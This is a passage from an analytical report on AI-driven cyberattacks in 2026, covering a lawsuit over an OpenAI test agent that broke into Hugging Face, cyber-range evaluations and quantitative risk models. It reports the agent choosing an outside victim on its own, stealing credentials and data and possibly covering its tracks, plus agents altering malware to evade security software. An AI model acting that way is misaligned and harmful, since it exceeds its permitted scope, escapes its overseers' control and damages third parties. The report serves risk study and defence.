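California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day that Google announced exploit_agent. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then obstructed the state's investigation. The state is seeking a court order, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

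OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. The Record reported in September that Google's Gemini had breached three companies during a security test, which supports OpenAI's point about other companies. But this doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight.

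*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that talk of "rogue" AI is a distraction. This makes sense as a legal strategy because a claim about careless testing requires only that the company should have known better, while hacking offences usually require someone who meant to break in, and there may be no such person here.

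### What "fully automated" means in each case

| | exploit_agent | OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What people wanted from it | Break-ins | A measurement of its hacking skill |
| Who chose the victims | Unclear | The agent |
| Flaws it used | Public, with a patch available | Some previously unknown |
| Stages known to have run without people | Writing exploits and getting in | From getting in to taking data |
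| Known harm | Unclear, with traces of French targets | Exposed datasets and credentials, compromised servers |

Otto's headline, which calls exploit_agent the first fully automated AI cyberattack, is true only in a narrow sense. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier, and part of the 460-target campaign that Unit 42 studied had also run without human decisions. Google's own claim covers only "threat actors", which excludes an accident at an AI company, and only attacks that automate the whole path from discovering a flaw to exploiting it.

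Both intrusions were more autonomous than GTG-1002's campaign, in which people still approved the key steps. The Hugging Face intrusion was also more autonomous than exploit_agent's attacks, in a way that this report's scale doesn't measure. Whoever started exploit_agent wanted it to break into websites, whereas the agent in OpenAI's test decided on its own to attack someone outside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion also covered more ATT&CK tactics, including Privilege Escalation, Credential Access and Lateral Movement.

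The accident probably shows more of what AI agents can do than exploit_agent does, because the agent ran on some of the best models available, without their usual safeguards. But exploit_agent better reflects what attackers are doing. Criminals may not need years to catch up, since models of similar ability tend to become more widely available.

### Attackers without a human motive

ATT&CK's tactics group actions by the attacker's aim, and they still apply to OpenAI's agent. It stole credentials to get further into the network, as a human intruder would, and a defender could list its actions under the usual tactics. Defenders can monitor for those actions without knowing whether the intruder is a spy, a thief or an AI agent from a test that went wrong.

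The sorting is harder when the agent's aim is unclear. noze lists cleanup among the agent's activities on the last day. That could mean covering its tracks, or just deleting temporary files, as programmers normally do at the end of a job. OpenAI can look for the reason in the agent's records, which a victim usually can't see.

The bigger problem is how organisations use the framework. Security teams often work out which groups are likely to attack them, such as thieves for a bank or spies for a defence contractor, and prepare for those groups' techniques first. Hugging Face would have had difficulty predicting an intruder seeking the answers to a test. exploit_agent may be hard to predict for a different reason, if it attacks whichever websites run the software it has just learned to exploit. The French victims may have had little in common except an uninstalled patch, although their concentration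 in one country suggests that someone chose them.

Faster patching would protect organisations against exploit_agent but not against the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agent used. Threats of punishment may deter the people behind exploit_agent and can pressure AI companies to test more carefully. Neither threats nor offers of payment have an obvious effect on an agent already at work.

Attacks without a human operator are also harder to attribute. Anthropic linked GTG-1002 to China partly through its operators' working hours and choice of targets. OpenAI's agent worked through the weekend, and its target didn't match any particular government's interests. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, but in its first public account it could not identify the model or company behind them.

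## Tests on simulated company networks

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agent broke into Hugging Face. Researchers often run such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where they can repeat an attack and compare models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published several rounds of results from its ranges in 2026.

### How a range test works

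AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network. It has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate parts of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The designers deliberately built in a chain of weaknesses, so that success at one step makes the next possible.

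*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which an agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent starts with access to the network and runs in a standard scaffold with ordinary security tools.

Each run has a budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million per run, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling the budget from 10 million to 20 million tokens helps about as much as doubling it from 50 million to 100 million. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with a larger budget,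 which a spy agency could easily afford.

AISI also scores partial progress. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, and AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes over several runs, so it can compare models that all fail to finish. But the steps aren't equally hard, so a model that completes 22 is not twice as capable as one that completes 11. AISI also can't tell from the step count whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

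A capture-the-flag puzzle usually tests one skill, whereas The Last Ones takes an agent through several ATT&CK tactics, including Discovery, Credential Access, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved to ranges partly because puzzles lack realism and complexity.

Long attacks are hard partly because small failure rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with no retries, would complete all 32 steps in only 19% of runs. At 99% per step, it would complete them in 72%. Real agents can retry, so these estimates are too low, but a modest gain in reliability at each step can still greatly increase how often an agent finishes.

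Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly describes models that do well on single tasks but fail to sequence them or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but a test that hides these failures seems to overestimate it.

Ranges also leave out parts of an attack. The Last Ones, for example, omits tricking employees into letting the attacker in and most of the preparation for an attack. It mostly tests work inside a network, which people using the banned accounts in Guru and colleagues' study rarely asked AI to help with.

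### The first complete successes

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

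AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because if both versions had a 45% chance of success in each run, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, so models from at least two companies could do it.

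Models that anyone can download were some months behind. The best one AISI had tested by the summer was GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to analyse its attack log. It got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. On AISI's shorter tasks, it was four months behind. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

### Zero Energy

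AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show which models were best. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Active Directory systems, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the network. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The agent starts on a computer connected to the network but has no account on the company's systems. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part.

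The biggest difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that AISI planted no weaknesses in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the purpose as testing whether models can find and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network whose design experts have reviewed. An agent that keeps looking on The Last Ones will eventually find a planted weakness, but on Zero Energy there was no guarantee that it would find anything.

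The two newest OpenAI models both solved the range, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed in every run.

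| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed per run on the much easier network in April.

Besides trying known tools, the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to an AISI account quoted by Zorz. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that AISI had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". AISI also considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

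### What 12 successes in 12 runs show

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it might still fail in other runs. If its chance of success in each run is p, and the runs are independent, its chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². The table gives this chance for several values of p, along with the chance of 11 successes in a row for GPT-6 Astra.

| True success rate | Chance of 12 in 12 | Chance of 11 in 11 |
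|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 28% | 31% |
| 95% | 54% | 57% |

A model that succeeds half the time would almost never succeed in all 12 runs, but one that succeeds 90% of the time would do so in more than a quarter of such tests. By the usual 5% standard, we can reject any success rate below about 78%, because the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would then be less than 5%. For GPT-6 Astra, which had one run interrupted, the limit is about 76%. Counting that run as a failure would lower the limit to 66%, but there is no reason to do that if the problem had nothing to do with the model.

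These limits apply only to further runs on Zero Energy under the same conditions. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so if it had an unusual weakness, the agent could have used it every time. To estimate how many hardened networks GPT-6.2 Astra could break into, AISI would have to test it on many of them.

### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) stresses that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public uses. They show what the models could do for someone who had them without safeguards, or in an internal company test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

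Security software ran automatically on the machines, but no person or AI was defending the network or responding to alerts. AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked the security fixes released from September onwards.

The most awkward problem with the test was a router configuration error that made the range easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the test is poor evidence that they could have broken through the network's outer defences. They still had to start without an account and gain control of the research systems, which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do, presumably with the same error in place.

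The mistake is also realistic. AISI and a specialist company spent five months on a small network and had government experts review its design, but still left a gap. A company with thousands of machines and a busy IT department will probably have more gaps.

Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. Zero Energy has no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. It also has no cloud services, which bring weaknesses as well as protections. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the results.

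### Ten professionals and the ARTEMIS agent

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a large university's live computer science network, with about 8,000 machines, instead of a simulated one. The researchers hired ten penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. Each tester received $2,000 and a student-level account, and could do up to ten hours of active work.

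The researchers gave the same job to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model directs other models to investigate several targets at once, and a separate component checks their findings before submission. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours and scored the first ten hours. They gave points for each vulnerability according to how serious it was and how much skill it took to find and exploit.

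| | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

Michael Coates cited this test to Congress. The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals on total score, though two professionals found more valid vulnerabilities, with 13 each. Its second place doesn't depend much on the scoring system, because it also came second for severity and third for complexity.

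The abstract compares the hourly cost of "certain" versions of ARTEMIS, $18, with $60 for a professional. The $18 version, which used only GPT-5, beat five of the ten professionals, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a human.

ARTEMIS worked on up to eight tasks in parallel, while one of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it. It also got into an old server that the humans gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page. But it struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found. When the researchers gave it hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests it was worse at noticing weaknesses than at exploiting them.

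The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 19.4 in a simpler research scaffold called CyAgent. This was partly because Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours.

A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, which would pay for less than three hours of a professional's time at the rate Lin and colleagues use. This is not a direct comparison, because the professionals never attempted Zero Energy.

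Irregular's more recent *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on its multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. Both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. The scores compare models with each other, so we can't use them to estimate how far ahead of the ten professionals a new version of ARTEMIS would be.

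### Do the results carry over to defended networks?

A common objection to all these tests is that they measure ability under favourable conditions, not real-world risk. An attack on a real company can fail because an employee sees an alert and disconnects a machine. An attacker also needs a motive and an AI model that will comply. Estimating expected harm from test scores therefore requires assumptions about defenders' responses, attackers' motives and model compliance, which risk models are meant to make explicit.

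Some of what happened in 2026 supports the objection. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If high scores led quickly to harm, two such models should have caused a visible increase in attacks by the summer. But Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September with no comparable rise in attacks.

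Researchers can test the lack of defenders more directly than the rest of the objection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that include defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers had success rates of 41% to 100% on ranges without defenders, and 0% to 55% after the researchers added AI defenders.

How much the AI defender helped depended heavily on the network. On a simulated military network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack within 48 minutes, and the attacker didn't compromise any of the 15 machines. On a simulated company network, the same model didn't contain the attack, but the attack took three times as long and reached 45% fewer machines. The researchers found that the quality of the monitoring mattered most, since a defender can't respond to activity it doesn't detect.

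Defenders help a great deal, but these numbers don't show how well they would do against the Astra models. The best attacker in that study, Claude Opus 4.6, completed only half the steps of The Last Ones on average. The defenders were AI agents watching networks of about 15 to 20 machines, while a real security team may have thousands to watch and may not work overnight.

Automatic defences are probably less of an obstacle than defenders who respond. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), some agents altered their malicious code to get past the security software on the target machines. Zero Energy also had security software, but it didn't stop either Astra model.

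The success of many attacks on defended networks would probably depend on whether the agent finishes before the security team responds. If the agent set off an alert soon after starting, a team that took a day to respond would be too late to stop GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, but would catch GPT-6 Astra's more than 18 hours before it finished. AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so we can't tell from those runs how many alerts an agent would set off if it tried to avoid them, or how much that would slow it down.

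Real networks also contain a lot of irrelevant activity and the remains of old problems. The university network in Lin and colleagues' study had both, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Old problems can help an attacker. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same system, so a company that cleans up only part of an intrusion could make the next one easier.

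Despite these differences, agents have already got into real networks. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, along with a more capable prototype that may have done the hardest parts. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. Many real organisations are evidently easier to break into than Zero Energy, even though they have people defending them.

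On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the NCSC attributes the trend largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A week later, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

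The November attacks suggest that a model doesn't have to complete a range to be useful to criminals. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model in AISI's summer tests, stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. An attacker who picks poorly protected victims may need a model for only a few of those steps and can do the rest by hand.

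## Risk models that put numbers on attack scenarios

An attacker who needs AI for only a few steps gains most if those steps normally hold attackers back. A score on a cyber range doesn't show which steps hold attackers back. Risk modellers try to find out by dividing an attack into stages, estimating what each stage costs or how often it fails, and estimating what changes when the attacker has AI.

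### What thirteen famous attacks would cost to repeat

Google's threat analysts had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks across more than 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this catalogue and records of past incidents to choose seven representative kinds of attack: phishing, malware, zero-day attacks, denial of service (flooding a service until it stops working), intercepting communication between two parties, and two common attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

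They compare the seven attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Just as statisticians price the same goods every year, security researchers could estimate the cost of the same attacks whenever a better AI model comes out. If the cost of one stage fell sharply, defenders would know where to expect trouble.

Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen historical attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage of an attack without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

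| Stage | Bottleneck in how many of the 13 attacks | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building the malicious tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Weaponisation is the most expensive stage, and if AI made it free, the average attack would cost 36% less. Free installation would save only 3%. These figures apply only to attackers who could carry out every stage without AI, so they leave out capability uplift.

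The figures are rough because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack. The thirteen attacks were also exceptionally damaging, so their costs may be a poor guide to the cost of ordinary crime. SolarWinds alone raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 puzzles, chosen because they required the bottleneck skills. The model solved 11, a result now mainly of historical interest, but its performance varied a lot by skill. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at hiding its activity, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and about 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got the syntax of a command wrong or kept trying small variations of a failed approach.

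The plan was to turn such results into a "cost differential score" for each AI model. The paper includes a heat map of possible savings but no new prices, and it is hard to see how prices could be derived from solve rates. A model that solves 30% of malware puzzles might save an attacker most of the work or almost none, depending on how long the attacker needs to check and fix what the model writes.

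### SaferAI's nine scenarios

A larger project led by SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, estimates harm in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They graded attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute.

| Attacker | Scenario |
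|---|---|
| Level 1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments |
| Level 2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords, followed by extortion |
| Level 2 | Phishing for logins to sell to other criminals |
| Level 3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service against a bank or online company |
| Level 3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
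| Level 3 | Ransomware against a large company |
| Level 4: a leading state hacking unit | Sabotage of a regional power company |
| Level 4 | Sabotage of a large power company |
| Level 5: a leading state's top-priority operation | Espionage against a maker of missiles and aircraft |

They preferred common attacks and dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking power stations. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. That saves effort, but it also makes it less surprising to find that AI increases the risk in most of the scenarios.

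Next, they went through ATT&CK's 14 tactics for each scenario and kept those where failure would end the attack. They sometimes set the chance of success at Reconnaissance and Resource Development to 100%, because a gang that fails at either never attempts the attack. They considered modelling a typical network in detail instead, but no single network represents all the others, and there is little data that detailed.

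They then estimated a baseline, meaning the harm these attackers would do without useful AI. Most of the figures come from the years before criminals used AI widely. The harm in each scenario follows from four numbers:

**expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success**

The probability of success is itself a product, with one probability for each tactic. (ARiES, which has a different purpose, adds its parts instead.)

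Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has five independent steps, each with a 0.6 chance of success. Multiplying these gives the whole attack a 7.8% chance of success (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). If AI raises each step's chance to 0.8, the attack's chance rises to 32.8%. Improving every step by a third therefore makes the attack more than four times as likely to succeed.

Suppose one of the five steps stays at 0.1 because AI doesn't help with it. Even if the other four became certain, the attack would succeed only 10% of the time. A company can therefore limit the whole attack by making one necessary step very hard, however good the attacker's AI is at the others.

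### Ransomware against a small company

The fullest published example involves gangs of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through an unpatched flaw in a public-facing system, steal data and encrypt the victim's files.

To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that about 200 affiliates are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those 200 attack companies like these. They also assumed that 40% of the remaining gangs both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about ten gangs, but other plausible assumptions give from 1 to 40.

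Each gang makes an estimated 200 attempts per year. Each attempt has nine uncertain steps, with these chances of success: Initial Access 60%, Execution 50%, Privilege Escalation 70%, Discovery 85%, Lateral Movement 65%, Collection 90%, Command and Control 90%, Exfiltration 85% and Impact 80%. Multiplying these gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. Ransom adds an average of $165,000 per victim, because about 30% of victims pay a ransom of about $550,000.

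Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed 128 times a year. At roughly $0.8 million per successful attack, the yearly harm would be about $102 million.

The total is plausible as an order of magnitude. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these gangs, worldwide ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024.

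However, the number of attempts is little more than a guess. Murray and colleagues calculated it in three ways and got 150, 350 and 400. They got 350 by taking about 35 successful attacks per gang per year, a figure suggested by records, and assuming that 10% of attempts succeed. The finished model has only 13 successes per gang. If 35 is right, the yearly harm would be about $280 million, regardless of how many attempts fail. Criminals and victims rarely report failures, so estimating successes directly may be more reliable than estimating attempts and success rates separately.

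### From benchmark scores to dollars

To estimate how AI changes these numbers, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For every number, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

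The questions linked the estimates to AI performance on two sets of tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. For example, an expert might estimate the chance that a gang would succeed at Execution if the gang had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert made 50 sets of estimates in each round.

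A program estimates the yearly total with a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times shows how the totals are distributed. Each run uses only one expert's values because mixing an optimist's with a pessimist's would partly cancel out their differences. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and intend it for other dangers from AI as well.

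The nine people gave estimates only for the scenario of ransomware against smaller companies. For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also used copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts in five roles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the simulated experts' answers for implausible values.

This is how the simulated experts' most likely values compare with the baseline in the ransomware scenario:

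| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves nearly all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

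None of the changes in the third column is large, but multiplied together they roughly double the expected harm. The changes in the last column increase it about fivefold.

The uncertainty is much larger than either increase. With the AI of October 2025, 90% of the simulated totals fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, so the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely total was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million without AI. These two figures aren't comparable enough to show whether AI makes a difference, because the first is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. Murray and colleagues compare averages instead, which include the small chance of very large losses.

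### Where the models show uplift

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated average yearly harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it. Harm from amateur phishing increased the most, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personal emails and researching victims. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and none of the four numbers in the formula explained most of the uplift across all the scenarios.

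Harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and top-level espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That happened to some extent in GTG-1002's campaign, where Claude reported passwords that didn't work, but the campaign suggests that AI still helped spies a lot overall.

Part of the fall is also an artefact of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues estimate averages for quantities such as the number of gangs with this formula, where *a* and *b* are the ends of the range and *m* is the most likely value:

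**average = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

Suppose the baseline estimate is 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40. The average is 13.5, because the range extends much further above 10 than below it. If a simulated expert also answers 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average is 10, so the number of gangs appears to fall by a quarter even though the best guess hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so "seven of nine" might have been higher with better elicitation.

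The paper's summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the ATT&CK tactics that gain most from AI. The detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation, and the pattern varies widely between scenarios. In some scenarios, the chance of success at Initial Access fell with AI even though total harm rose.

These studies measure different things, so the results don't necessarily contradict those of Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that weaponisation and reconnaissance were the most expensive stages. Nor do they necessarily conflict with the evidence from the banned Claude accounts, most of whose users wanted help developing tools. A tactic that Murray and colleagues set at 100% can't improve, however much cheaper it gets. If AI helps a gang write better malware during Resource Development, their model counts the benefit under Execution, when the malware gets past the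 victim's antivirus. The list is therefore not a ranking of where attackers use AI.

The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any scenario. According to the simulated experts' reasoning, more attacks would draw more police attention and require more infrastructure. This reasoning looks doubtful after 2026, when one attacker's system tried more than 460 targets and speed was the clearest gain for criminals. But most attempts in that campaign failed early, so they may have cost the attacker little and caused little harm.

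A multiplier also doesn't show which scenario deserves the most attention. If AI increases the harm from an attack by half, and that attack already causes $100 million a year in harm, the extra harm is $50 million. If AI multiplies $1 million in harm by ten, the extra harm is only $9 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a risk model with nearly the same formula, but it measures AI's contribution as the difference in dollars between harm with AI and harm without it. The difference is more useful for setting priorities, but it needs a reliable baseline. A multiplier is less sensitive to some errors, because those that change both figures by the same factor cancel out.

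### Nine people and five simulated experts

Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts. For probabilities, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps also multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

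Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human experts in the one scenario where we can compare them, so their results for the other eight may be too low. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because five copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because that AI could also solve all the easier ones. Some of the human estimates were odd too. One person gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty.

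The humans' reasons are at least as useful as their numbers. Some thought that AI would bring few new gangs into ransomware, because the hardest part is getting accepted by an established operation. LockBit, once the largest such operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old ransomware code that anyone can download. But victims are more likely to pay a group they have heard of, so an unknown gang with excellent AI might still earn little.

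The experts also disagreed strongly about Lateral Movement. Those who expected a large gain pointed out that an AI able to solve the hardest puzzles could do hours of patient trial and error. Others thought the trial and error would set off alarms. The simulated experts mostly expected little change because they believed the layout of the victim's network matters more than the attacker's skill. By late 2026, agents had moved through several real networks. This supports those who expected AI to help, but we can't tell from it whether 70% or 90% is the right figure.

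Adding more experts would not necessarily remove these disagreements. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as someone aware of being an outlier might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another, so at least some experts were much more confident than their disagreement with the others seemed to justify.

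### When one success makes the next more likely

The invented example above assumed the steps were independent, but steps in real attacks rarely are. A company that forgets to install patches has often neglected other things too, so an attacker who gets in easily will probably find the next step easy as well.

In another invented example, an attack has five steps. Half of all companies are easy targets, where each step succeeds 90% of the time, and half are hard targets, where each succeeds 30% of the time. Attacks succeed 59% of the time at the easy companies and almost never at the hard ones, so the overall rate is about 30%. That is nearly four times the 7.8% obtained by multiplying together the average success rates for the five steps, which are 60% each.

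Murray and colleagues tried to avoid this error by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. In the example, experts who reasoned perfectly would answer 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, because each success makes it more likely that the target is an easy one. These figures multiply to the correct 30%. But experts who took the question literally and considered only the previous step would answer 60% and then 75% for each later step, which multiplies to 19%. Few people can do such calculations in their heads, and Murray and colleagues also asked the experts to allow for tactics that an attacker uses several times in one intrusion.

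This mistake could seriously affect the dollar estimates. It probably affects the estimates of AI's uplift less, since it would lower the figures both with and without AI.

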